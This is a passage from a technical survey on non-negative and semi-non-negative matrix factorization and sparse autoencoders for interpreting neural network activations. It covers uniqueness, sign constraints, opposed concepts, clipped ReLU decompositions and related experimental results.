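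Splitting the table raises the number of factors it needs from two to three. In every exact non-negative fit with three factors, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) must both be directions, up to scale, because neither can be a sum of other non-negative patterns. The mixed sample is then made up entirely of (0, 1, 0, 0), so the factor for concept 1 has a coefficient of zero even though the sample contains concept 1.

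Splitting preserves addition only if the concepts in a sample never push the same unit in opposite directions. If the signs of two concept directions are unrelated, they differ at about half the units, so nearly every sample that contains both concepts would violate this condition.

Another option is to relax the constraint slightly. In *End-to-End Trainable Weakly Non-Negative Factorization*, Kobayashi and Watanabe allow negative entries in both B and A but penalise them 100 times as heavily as positive entries of the same size. On photographs of faces, the most negative entry in either factor was only −0.03. They tested the method only on non-negative data, including the rectified outputs of ResNet-50, and removed 64 signed measurements from another dataset before using it, so their results do not show how the method would handle signed activations.

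### Directions made from samples

Convex NMF leaves the data as they are and restricts the directions in a different way. Ding and colleagues defined it in the same paper as semi-NMF, and *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

X ≈ XWA

where W and A have no negative entries. The columns of W usually add up to 1, so each concept direction, a column of XW, is a weighted average of real samples. The directions can have either sign because the samples can. Addition still works, and an analyst can inspect the samples from which a direction was made. *Tensor Algebra and its Applications to Data Science and Statistics* (2022) notes that the factors also tend to be sparse in practice, although the formula does not ask for this.

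The drawback is that each concept must appear almost alone in some samples. Suppose every sample mixes the example's two concepts in the proportion 3:1 or 1:3, giving (2, 1) or (−2, 3). Every average of these lies between them, but the true directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), lie outside that range.

An exact convex NMF with linearly independent directions therefore requires separability by samples, meaning that for each factor, some sample contains only that factor. The cone of directions must contain all the samples, and since each direction is an average of samples, the cone of samples must contain all the directions. The two cones are then the same, and each edge of the cone is a sample. The exact solution is also unique, because a cone has only one set of edges. Samples with only one factor may be scarce in text.

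### How little semi-NMF forbids

Semi-NMF avoids all of these problems because it requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. Barez and colleagues report that most work on factorizing activations has moved to semi-NMF for this reason. But requiring non-negative coefficients rules out very few factorizations.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that any factorization with k factors, whatever the signs of its coefficients, can be turned into a semi-NMF with at most k + 1 factors and exactly the same product. The construction has two steps:

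1. Add one direction, b₀ = −(b₁ + … + bₖ), with a coefficient of zero in every sample. The k + 1 directions now add up to zero, so raising all the coefficients of a sample by the same amount leaves the sample unchanged.
2. In each sample, find the most negative coefficient, −m, and add m to all k + 1 coefficients. None of them is now negative.

Their example of a table that needs the extra factor has two units and three samples:

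| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With signed coefficients, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough, and sample 3 has coefficients −1 and −1. With non-negative coefficients, two directions can only reach samples between them, in a wedge narrower than 180 degrees. The three samples point to 0, 90 and 225 degrees, so no such wedge contains all three. The construction adds the direction (−1, −1) and raises the coefficients of sample 3 from (−1, −1, 0) to (0, 0, 1).

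Non-negative coefficients on the same three directions can reproduce any sample, so once the extra factor is available, the sign rule does not restrict which samples the factorization can fit. For example, the point (2, −3) can be written with coefficients (2, −3, 0). Adding 3 to each coefficient gives (5, 0, 3), which are all non-negative and reproduce the same point: 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−1, −1) = (2, −3).

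For approximate fits, Gillis and Kumar deduce that the best semi-NMF with k factors has an error no larger than the best unrestricted factorization with k − 1. With 100 factors, requiring non-negative coefficients raises the error no more than removing one factor from the unrestricted factorization would. The tiny gap between the two methods on Ding and colleagues' small example, mentioned in the first section, is therefore unsurprising.

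### When no extra factor is needed

Sometimes the k original factors are enough. If k is the rank of the table, the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it with signed coefficients, then no extra factor is needed exactly when all the non-zero samples lie strictly inside one half-space. This means that there is a vector z, with one weight per unit, such that

zᵀxⱼ > 0 for every non-zero sample xⱼ

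The three samples (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) from the previous example satisfy this condition with z = (1, 2), since their dot products with z are 1, 1 and 2. Checking the condition for a whole activation matrix means solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers handle efficiently.

The condition is necessary because, in a semi-NMF with k independent directions, one can choose z so that zᵀbᵢ = 1 for every direction bᵢ. Then zᵀxⱼ is the sum of the coefficients of sample xⱼ, which is positive unless the sample is zero. The condition is also sufficient because, if such a z exists, some weighted sum of the coefficient rows is positive in every nonzero sample. Adding a large enough multiple of this sum to each row makes every coefficient non-negative, and a matching change to the directions keeps the product the same.

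Gillis and Kumar point out that this second construction usually leaves a single zero in each row of coefficients, so each concept would be absent from only one sample. The factorization would satisfy the sign constraint but defeat its main purpose, which is to make each concept absent from most samples.

Non-negative data always meet the condition, since z can be a vector of ones. Semi-NMF therefore adds almost nothing to an ordinary singular value decomposition when applied to the outputs of a rectifier. In nearly all such cases, the two have the same error and one is a simple transformation of the other. Gillis and Kumar conclude that for these data "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table". Plain NMF is more useful for a rectified layer because it also requires the directions to be non-negative.

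### What mean-centring does

Analysts often subtract each unit's average before factorizing, as principal component analysis requires. Centred data never meet the half-space condition unless they are all zero, because the samples add up to the zero vector. For any z, the numbers zᵀxⱼ therefore add up to zero and cannot all be positive. The three samples in Gillis and Kumar's example also add up to zero, which is why they need a third factor.

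Centring also changes what a coefficient of zero means. In the dog table of the first section, the snout coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1. After centring they become −1, 0, 0 and 1. The region without a snout now has a negative amount of snout, and the regions with an average amount appear to have none. Semi-NMF cannot fit these numbers with two factors in the true directions. A support constraint makes the problem worse by forcing the first coefficient to zero when its correct value is −1.

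For anchored factorization, it is therefore better not to centre the data. If the samples share an offset that no concept explains, a fitted bias vector like the one in the hospital model can absorb it while leaving absent concepts at zero. But the labels must restrict the bias vector, which can otherwise weaken the non-negativity constraint as much as an extra factor does. Setting the bias to −m(b₁ + … + bₖ) raises every coefficient in the table by m, and a large enough m makes them all non-negative.

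### What has to make the factors unique

Sign constraints alone never make a semi-NMF with two or more factors unique. An analyst can always make the exchange from the previous section, subtracting a positive multiple of b₂ from b₁ and raising the coefficients of concept 2 to compensate. Plain NMF allows this only until an entry of the first direction would become negative, while semi-NMF allows any multiple. Geometrically, semi-NMF removes the outer limit on the cone around the data, so any wider cone around the same samples is also a solution.

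An extra factor makes the choice even wider. An analyst can pick any k independent directions that span the data, add the negative of their sum, and obtain an exact semi-NMF. Any meaning found in the resulting directions comes from how the analyst picked them.

Choosing among the solutions therefore requires another criterion. The exchange above puts more of concept 2 into every sample that contains concept 1, so it fills in zeros and increases the coefficients. Gillis and Kumar suggest adding a preference for sparse coefficients, which works against both changes. The extreme case of sparsity is k-means clustering, with one active factor per sample.

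A preference for narrow cones has a similar effect. The minimum-volume rule described earlier allows signed directions, and its solution is provably unique when the samples are mixed widely enough. Dreisigmeyer (2017), in *Tight Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, chooses directions whose non-negative mixtures cover as little as possible beyond the data. Unlike in convex NMF, the directions need not be averages of samples. This method is a compromise when pure samples are missing, but the tightest cone is again wrong when the samples cover only part of the true cone.

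Labels can block the exchange by ruling out concept 2 in some sample that contains concept 1. They also block the k + 1 construction, because it adds the same amount to every coefficient of a sample and so removes the zeros that the labels require. Correct labels that meet the intersection condition therefore determine the directions even in signed data.

### Hard with a single factor

Exact semi-NMF is easy to compute, unlike exact NMF. Finding the rank of the table, checking the half-space condition and applying one of the two constructions all take polynomial time. But noisy data allow only an approximate fit, and Gillis and Kumar proved that finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one factor.

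Their argument starts from the best fit for a single row of coefficients a, scaled to length 1. The best direction for this row is Xa, and the remaining squared error is

‖X‖² − aᵀ(XᵀX)a

so the task is to maximise aᵀ(XᵀX)a. Without a rule on signs, the answer is the leading eigenvector of XᵀX, which is easy to find. If a must be non-negative and X has both signs, the problem becomes as hard as checking whether a symmetric matrix C satisfies vᵀCv ≥ 0 for every non-negative v, which is a known hard problem. For non-negative X the difficulty disappears, because the leading eigenvector can then be chosen without negative entries.

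In practice, analysts use the alternating algorithms described earlier. Gillis and Kumar note that the updates of Ding and colleagues may stop at a point where small changes would still lower the error. They recommend updating one row of A at a time with an exact formula, which converges faster. The result still depends on the starting point. On artificial tables with 100 units, 200 samples and 80 factors, for which the best possible error was known, random starts gave errors that were on average 5.5% above it after 100 rounds. A start based on the half-space condition reached the best possible error. The k + 1 construction was usually a worse starting point than random numbers, despite the guarantee on its error.

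Sometimes no best factorization exists. Gillis and Kumar give the samples (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). They all lie in one half-plane, but the first two are on its edge and point in opposite directions, so two factors cannot reproduce all three exactly. With the directions (1, δ) and (−1, δ), the first two samples are each off by δ, and the third is exact if both its coefficients are 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.1, the squared error is 0.02 and both coefficients are 5. At δ = 0.01, the squared error is 0.0002 and both coefficients are 50. As δ shrinks, the error approaches zero without reaching it, and the coefficients grow without limit.

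Gillis and Kumar consider such tables unlikely. They arise when the best cone around the data would have to widen into a full half-space. A network that represents opposite concepts by opposite directions could produce a table close to this kind. An analyst would then see two directions become nearly opposite, with coefficients that keep growing in samples that contain neither concept.

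## Opposite concepts and the sign of coefficients

Non-negative coefficients suit a concept like a snout, which an image region either lacks or contains in some amount. Other concepts come in pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, and for these a negative coefficient could also be meaningful.

### Absence and opposition

If a network represents sadness as the reverse of happiness, a single direction b can describe both. A happy sentence then has a positive coefficient, a sad one a negative coefficient, and a train timetable a coefficient of zero. A yes-or-no label for "happy" is "no" for both the sad sentence and the timetable, so it doesn't distinguish sad text from neutral text.

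A support constraint sets the coefficient to zero for each "no". This is right for the timetable but wrong for the sad sentence, whose activation contains −b. Other factors then have to account for the difference, as they do after a false "absent" label. Suppose 120 samples all mention rain and none is happy, so the labels allow only rain, but 20 of the samples are also sad. With perpendicular directions of equal length and coefficients of 1, as in the earlier example of false labels, the direction for rain tilts by the same 11 degrees, this time toward −b, even though every label is true.

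An analyst can avoid this by allowing negative coefficients and ruling out the factor only in neutral samples, or by giving sadness its own factor. The first option works only if the two concepts lie on one line.

### Whether opposites point in opposite directions

Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports no negative values for any pair of opposite emotions in any model tested. The best-separated pairs were loving and hostile in Mistral 7B, at 0.182, and happy and sad in SmolLM2, at 0.322.

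These positive values may come from a large offset m that all the activations share, since language models' activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone. If happy samples lie at m + b and sad ones at m − b, with m perpendicular to b and 1.4 times as long, their cosine similarity is 0.32 even though they lie in exactly opposite directions from m.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) removes such an offset by subtracting the average over all emotions and components found in neutral text. Optimistic and upset then have a similarity of −0.83. Subtracting an average creates some opposition by itself, since two emotion vectors centred on their own average become exact opposites. But with eight emotion vectors of equal length, the average similarity between pairs would be only −0.14, so centring probably does not explain most of the −0.83.

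The sign of a coefficient depends on where zero is. In an anchored factorization, zero should mean "neither happy nor sad". A fitted bias vector can achieve this if enough neutral samples are labeled as having neither emotion.

### One axis, two features

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that SAEs should allow negative coefficients. An SAE with only non-negative coefficients needs two features to represent both ends of an axis such as male–female.

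SAEs do split some axes in this way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Each feature's score was the product of two cosine similarities with another feature, one between the directions the encoder reads and one between the directions the decoder adds. Two exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so the SAE was using two features for one axis.

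The two ends of such a line often do not have opposite meanings. In one text, a pair in Gemma seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line may track the current topic, whatever it is.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) explains when an SAE uses two opposite features for data that vary along a single line. If the SAE penalises the sum of its coefficients and the penalty is small, the best solution uses one feature when the data are at their minimum more than half the time, and two opposite features otherwise.

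A concept with no opposite can still be split into two features with opposite directions. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 30 contain none of a concept, 40 contain one unit and 30 contain two. With a bias of zero, one feature can represent the concept with coefficients that add up to 40 + 60 = 100. If the bias already includes one unit, a feature with direction b adds a unit to the 30 samples that contain two, a feature with direction −b removes a unit from the 30 that contain none, and the coefficients add up to only 60. The second feature is active exactly where the concept is absent, so someone who named it from its strongest examples could mistake absence for an opposite.

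### Selecting by absolute size

An SAE's encoder gives each feature a score, which may be negative. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, except any that are negative, and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If the scores are 3, −5, 1 and −2 and k is 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −5, 0, 0).

Zhu and colleagues derive both rules from the problem of finding the vector z closest to the scores u with at most k non-zero entries. Setting an entry to zero adds its square to the error, so the best z keeps the k entries of u with the largest absolute values. TopK adds the condition that no entry of z is negative. Dorrell notes that the opposite pairs disappear in SAEs that select by absolute value.

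Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They compared AbsTopK with TopK and with JumpReLU, which keeps every score above a threshold. On six tests in each of the eight layers, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 cases and tied in one. TopK or JumpReLU scored best in the other seven, including the test of how well a few features predict a text's category in the later layer of Qwen3. Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, and they are reported without error bars.

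One test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, deletes the features related to gender, and measures how much better the classifier then identifies the profession. AbsTopK scored highest in all eight layers. In the earlier Qwen3 layer, it achieved 35% of the possible improvement, compared with 28% for JumpReLU and 26% for TopK. A signed feature should help most on this test, because deleting it removes both ends of the gender axis at once. However, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) omits the test because a 2026 audit had questioned its reliability.

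Another experiment used features to make models respond more safely, and measured how much general knowledge they lost. It included difference-in-means, which uses labels and takes the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. The results for the same Qwen3 layer were:

| Method | Safety (HarmBench) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
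| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

In the other three layers tested, difference-in-means was safer than AbsTopK by 0.3 to 1 point, while AbsTopK kept as much knowledge or slightly more. Negative coefficients improved the SAEs, but only to about the level of a simple method that uses labels.

### A gate with two thresholds

The sign-aware gated autoencoder of Wieciech and colleagues also gives each feature one direction and lets its coefficient be positive or negative, but it does not fix the number of active features. It measures how far a sample extends along the feature's direction, and a gate compares a rescaled version of this number with two thresholds. The feature is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one, and exactly zero in between. A separate calculation sets the size of the coefficient, so the thresholds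 and the sparsity penalty do not shrink it.

The design works well on artificial data made up of signed axes. With 128 axes, an ordinary gated SAE with 128 features failed to recover the negative amounts. It needed 256 features to recover both signs, while the sign-aware version did so with 128 and had nearly the same error.

On Pythia 1B and SmolLM3 3B, Wieciech and colleagues compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 features to an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768, at three places in each model and with about 64 features active per token. The variance the two SAEs explained differed by at most about two percentage points, in either direction. Many of the ordinary SAE's features were never active, so this does not show that half of them were duplicates of opposite sign. At one place in Pythia, 74% were never active, leaving about 8,600 in use, while nearly all 16,384 sign-aware features were active.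 When the two SAEs had equal widths, the sign-aware version explained 1.3 to 1.7 points more variance in the outputs of the feed-forward layers and slightly less in the outputs of the attention layers.

The most informative result comes from a test of whether a feature's two sides have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues took 150 features that had both positive and negative coefficients and showed two language models text samples from each side, without saying which side was which. The models described the sides and then classified how they were related. They agreed on 135 features, and found a clear opposition in only two of these (1.5%). They called the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for sides paired at random (65%). The rates for AbsTopK features (59%) and nearly opposite pairs from ordinary SAEs (63%) were only slightly lower.

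The judges agreed only moderately, and they could interpret both sides, at least partly, for 36% of the features, so the audit may have missed some oppositions. The audit still weakens the argument from pairs like male and female. The training objective rewards any pairing that reduces the number of features needed, whether or not a person would call the two sides opposites.

The signs did matter for steering. Pushing a signed feature up or down shifted the model's next-token predictions in nearly opposite ways, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite. For nearly opposite pairs of ordinary features, the score was between −0.38 and −0.71, so both pushes changed the predictions in similar ways. A pair with directions exactly b and −b would avoid this problem, because adding −b to an activation is the same as subtracting b.

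### Reasons to keep coefficients non-negative

A non-negative coefficient can naturally be read as an amount. One region can contain twice as much fur as another, but it can't contain a negative amount. Most concepts an analyst might label, such as dogs, commas or court citations, have no opposite, so a negative coefficient for them only lets one factor cancel part of another.

Signed coefficients also leave more room for a wrong name. If the labels fix only what the positive side of a factor means, the fit can use its negative side for an unlabelled concept wherever the labels allow the factor. Wieciech and colleagues calculate what such sharing costs. For two equally common concepts that never occur together, with directions of length 1 and a cosine similarity c of zero or less, the best shared direction leaves a share

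(1 + c)/2

of their squared length unexplained. This is zero for exact opposites and half for concepts at right angles. An SAE with too few features may accept that loss. For happy and sad at the measured similarity of 0.322, the best shared direction lies between the two and gives both emotions the same sign, so it cannot tell them apart unless a bias vector first removes the offset.

Non-negativity also fixes the sign of each direction. This matters less when there are labels, because one sample known to be happy is enough to tell which end of the line is "happy".

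Signed coefficients also reduce the number of factors only slightly if opposites are rare. If a fraction p of N concepts belong to opposed pairs, a signed factorization needs N(1 − p/2) factors instead of N. With 10% of concepts in pairs, it needs only 5% fewer factors. A later experiment on image models tests non-negativity more directly by removing the constraint from labelled cones.

### Anchoring an opposed pair

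An analyst can keep the coefficients non-negative by giving happy and sad a factor each, with directions b and −b and separate labels. Unlike splitting every unit by sign, this leaves the activations as they are, so effects still add up and can cancel. If h and s are the amounts of happiness and sadness, the two factors contribute:

| Labels allow | Contribution | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
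| Neither | 0 | both coefficients are zero |
| Happy only | hb | h |
| Sad only | −sb | s |
| Both | (h − s)b | only the difference h − s |

The two directions add to zero, so they are linearly dependent, and the usual proof of uniqueness does not apply to the full set of factors. The intersection argument still works for each concept separately. Suppose that some samples contain happiness and a dog, others contain happiness and a car, and none contain sadness. These groups have only happiness in common, so under the same assumptions as before they determine the line through b. Two similar groups of sad samples give the same line. Non-negativity is then needed to assign one half of the line to each factor.

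The analyst can fit the two directions separately, using samples with only one of the emotions, without assuming that the directions are opposite. The fitted directions can then form any angle, and a cosine similarity near −1 would be evidence that the network represents the concepts as opposites. Requiring one direction to be −b in advance would hide the difference if the true angle were smaller than 180°.

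Samples that allow both concepts are a problem even with perfect data. An activation of 2b could have coefficients (2, 0), (3, 1) or (7, 5), since adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Choosing the pair with the smallest total gives a unique answer, (2, 0), but always sets at least one emotion to zero. A bittersweet sentence with three units of each would come out as (0, 0), like the timetable. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the two sentences have identical activations along this line. If the network represents mixed feelings, it must do so in another direction, which would need its own factor and label.

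The earlier advice to allow a concept whenever its absence is uncertain has limits for opposed pairs. If both concepts are allowed in every sample, their individual coefficients are undetermined throughout. The analyst can safely allow both in doubtful cases only when interpreting just the difference between the coefficients, and only with enough samples that allow one concept but not the other to determine the directions.

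Nearly opposite directions cause a milder version of the same problem. When two directions are 170 degrees apart, the activations determine both coefficients in principle, but if every unit has equal noise, the sum of the coefficients is about 11 times as uncertain as their difference. Labels that mark both concepts as absent in neutral samples also prevent the fit from imitating something else with two large coefficients whose contributions nearly cancel.

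If samples are labelled only "happy" or "not happy", the analyst can still add a second factor and allow it in every "not happy" sample. Its coefficient can be positive for the sad sentence and zero for the timetable, which distinguishes the two. But the factor may represent anger, boredom or any other unlabelled concept that appears in the samples without happiness, so the analyst can identify it as sadness only by adding a label for "sad".

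## Hidden states in which few units are active

Plain NMF can use a rectifier's outputs unchanged, but most of them may be zero, and zeros are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Active units and active concepts

Unit sparsity means few units are active in a sample, so its column of X is mostly zeros. Concept sparsity means few concepts occur in the sample, so its column of A is mostly zeros. An analyst can measure unit sparsity by counting the zeros in X, but has to infer concept sparsity from a factorization or labels.

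Having few active units does not imply having few concepts, or vice versa. A sample with a single concept has no inactive units if that concept's direction raises every unit. If directions can have negative entries, one concept can lower units that another raises, so a sample with many concepts may have few active units.

### How many zeros current models produce

*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of zeros in the feed-forward layers of two language models that use squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H 8B, 92.7% of the outputs were exactly zero, and the lowest figure in 256 batches of text was 91.8%. In the much smaller Modded-NanoGPT, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Neither model had a training objective that rewarded zeros. Feed-forward layers typically have three to five times as many units as inputs, so many units can be active even when most outputs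 are zero. With 92.7% zeros, a layer of 20,000 units would have about 1,460 active units, which could represent anywhere from a few concepts to hundreds.

The zeros occur mainly inside the feed-forward layers. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) replaced SiLU with ReLU in a small language model and continued training it. Almost 88% of the inputs to the feed-forward layer's final projection became zero, compared with only 1–3% for most of the model's other projections.

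Models with SiLU or GELU gates have almost no exact zeros. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest activations to zero and recorded the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, this share tended to grow with model size and was generally highest for the gated products. The tests were mostly questions about reasoning and general knowledge, so they may miss damage to grammar like that described earlier for clipped negative values.

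Training can also enforce unit sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, that keeps only a fixed number of units active for each token. Forcing sparsity can leave some units unused. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, with its recommended penalty on large activations, more than 30% of the units were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Such units add rows of zeros to X and provide no information about concepts.

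### What a zero hides

A rectifier outputs zero whenever the pre-activation is zero or less, so pre-activations of −0.01 and −50 give the same output. X is therefore a clipped copy of the pre-activation matrix, which may have a much lower rank. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so the rank of that matrix is at most the number of inputs, plus one if the units have biases. In a typical feed-forward layer, this limit is a third to a fifth of the number of units.

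Clipping can raise the rank. Suppose concept 1 has the direction (1, −2, 1) and concept 2 has the direction (−2, 1, 1):

| | Concept 1 alone | Concept 2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | (1, −2, 1) | (−2, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| After clipping | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

Before clipping, the last sample is the sum of the other two, so the rank is two. After clipping, no sample is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is three. The sample with two concepts also has fewer active units than the samples with one concept.

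An exact NMF of the clipped table needs a third factor, such as (0, 0, 1), which an analyst could mistake for a separate concept. With only the two clipped directions, the best fit gives the last sample 2/3 of each concept instead of 1. Correct labels do not help here because they already allow both concepts in that sample.

The rank can rise much further. Take six units that each respond to one of six compass bearings, 60 degrees apart, and six samples with those bearings. Let unit i, with preferred bearing θᵢ, have the pre-activation

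2 cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − 1

for a sample with bearing θⱼ. This is 1 for the unit's own bearing, 0 for the two neighbouring bearings, and −2 or −3 for the rest. After clipping, each sample activates exactly one unit, so the table has rank six and an exact NMF has six factors. But the formula expands to 2 cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + 2 sin θᵢ sin θⱼ − 1, which has only three. Saul, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Subzero matrix completion for sparse data analysis*, give the same construction for any number of units from three upward. NMF would find a separate concept for every bearing, although the units respond to a single continuous quantity.

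This affects the use of NMF to measure a network's complexity. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a 2019 thesis, uses the smallest number of factors in an exact NMF of a network's activations to bound how much the network has memorised. Some of those factors may exist only because of clipping.

### Fitting the clipped matrix

One remedy is to include the clipping in the model:

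X ≈ max(0, BA)

Saul introduced this decomposition in 2022. In its usual form, B and A can both have entries of either sign. A zero in X then requires only that the matching entry of BA is zero or negative. If x is an entry of X and y the matching entry of BA, the usual error is

(x − y)² if x > 0, and max(0, y)² if x = 0

so the hidden values (−1, −1, 2) fit the observed sample (0, 0, 2) with no error, whereas ordinary least squares would give an error of 2. A common algorithm first replaces each zero in X with the model's current value for it, or leaves it at zero if that value is positive. It then updates B and A by ordinary least squares and repeats.

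Gillis, Porcelli and Seraghiti point out in *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition* (2025) that the model is useful only for sparse data, since a table with few zeros leaves few entries to fill in. Sparsity is not always enough, though. Saul and colleagues prove that the rank of BA is at least the rank of any block of X whose entries are all positive. They also give a table with more than 60% zeros for which filling in the zeros can at most halve the rank when the table is large.

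Their main test used a map of 139,255 cells in a fruit fly's nervous system that gives the number of connections from each cell to every other. They fitted 16 factors to these counts and checked how often a cell and its nearest neighbour, judged by their coefficients, belonged to different broad types. This happened for 1.1% of cells, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary singular value decomposition with 16 factors and 1.7% for one with 1,024. The best result came after five passes through the data. After 1,000 passes the mismatch rate rose to 2.7%, so fitting the connection counts more closely made the factors less informative about cell types.

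### Whether the clipped factors are unique

Without sign constraints, the factors are not unique, because every alternative (BQ)(Q⁻¹A) is allowed. The product may also be undetermined. For a table with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), Gillis and colleagues show that every table with rows (1, −v) and (−1/v, 1), for any positive v, is an equally good one-factor fit after clipping. With the error function above, this table has no best fit, because the error keeps falling as one hidden value goes to minus infinity.

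Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Matrix Completion with ReLU Sampling*, prove that the positive entries determine the hidden ones under certain conditions. Their result covers symmetric tables of known rank, but a table of units by samples is not symmetric. Even for symmetric tables, the factors are determined only up to a rotation.

For a network, one exact solution is already known, because B can be the layer's input weights and A its inputs, so an exact fit is not evidence that the factors are concepts. An analyst with access to the model can also record the pre-activations and apply semi-NMF to them, but the fit then depends on differences between negative values, which the rectifier removes before any later layer receives them.

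None of these papers uses labels in the fit. Saul and colleagues used the cell types only to test the finished factors. It would be easy to add support constraints by setting the coefficients that the labels rule out to zero, but they would determine less than they do in a linear model. When a sample contains only concept 1, clipping sets the outputs for the negative entries of its direction to zero, so only the positive entries can be seen. To learn a negative entry, the analyst needs samples in which another concept keeps that unit active. In the example, concept 1 in amount 1 and concept 2 in amount 3 give unit 2 an output of −2 + 3 = 1. If the analyst can determine those two amounts from other units, they can recover the −2 from this output. The intersection argument for labels also requires samples that lie in flat planes, and clipping bends the planes.

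### More pure samples, fewer mixtures

Concept sparsity makes samples with a single concept more common, which helps to meet the separability condition. Suppose that 10,000 samples contain 30 concepts, all equally common and independent of one another. The expected numbers of samples are:

| Share of samples with a given concept | Samples with it | Samples with it alone | Samples with it and a given second concept |
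|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 47 | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |

When each concept is active in 2% of samples, it occurs alone more than twice as often as when each is active in 10%. At 0.1%, nearly every occurrence is pure, but there are only ten of them, so the problems described earlier for rare exceptions return. There are also almost no mixtures from which to learn the negative entries that clipping hides. Real concepts are not independent, and a layer probably represents far more than 30, so pure samples will be scarcer than in the table.

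Unit sparsity can help in a similar way by making it more likely that some units serve only one concept. But counting zeros does not show how many concepts a unit serves, because a unit that is active on 7% of tokens could serve one concept that occurs in 7% of them or seven concepts that each occur in 1%.

### Large values and locked zeros

When most entries are zero, a few large ones can dominate the squared error. Squared ReLU makes this worse because it turns pre-activations of 1 and 10 into outputs of 1 and 100. A 10% error in each output then adds 0.01 and 100 to the squared error, so the larger output counts 10,000 times as much. Taking square roots of the outputs before factorizing reduces the ratio to 100. Using the I-divergence from the hospital method does the same, because for a given percentage error it grows in proportion to the output.

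In *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions*, Awari, Gillis and Vandaele (2025) tested the sum of absolute differences as an alternative to least squares for the clipped model. They turned random pixels in images of handwritten digits black or white and compared the reconstructions with the clean originals. With 20% of the pixels corrupted, the relative error was 57% for least squares and 46% for absolute differences. On clean images, least squares did better (16% against 22%). The choice of error function therefore depends on whether the largest activations are noise or signal.

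Zeros also cause problems for the multiplicative updates described earlier, which cannot change a coefficient once it is zero. Gillis and Kumar call this locking. Very small coefficients can recover, but slowly. One that has shrunk to a billionth has to double 30 times to get back to about 1. To avoid starting with locked coefficients, Ding and colleagues added 0.2 to every initial coefficient. This does not prevent locking later, for example when a small number rounds to zero. The row-by-row updates that Gillis and Kumar recommend avoid locking because they compute each coefficient afresh from the data and the other factors.

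Locking makes support constraints easy to enforce, because an analyst can set the forbidden coefficients to zero at the start and multiplicative updates will keep them at zero.

### Concept signals in the tail

Labels often cover whole passages or image regions, but a concept may be clearly detectable in only a few of the tokens they cover. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues reported this for transformers that process text and images in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (December 2025). They scored each token by the dot product of its activation with a concept vector. At the best layer, on average only about 40% of the tokens labelled as containing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the scores of tokens from samples without it.

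The highest scores were much more reliable. To decide whether a concept occurred anywhere in a sample, Goldberg and colleagues checked whether its top-scoring token passed a threshold. On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.83 on one set of photographs, while using the average over all tokens scored 0.67. For emotions in text, the scores were 0.45 and 0.28. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the labelled tokens passed the threshold, except for concepts from SAEs, where results were similar across a wide range of thresholds.

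Tokens outside the 5–10% may still carry information, because a detector that uses only the top token needs a strict threshold. Every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If 2% of unrelated tokens pass the threshold, a passage of 100 independent tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The overlap between the two groups of scores is more direct evidence than the 5–10% figure that many labelled tokens look like background, although a better concept vector might separate them.

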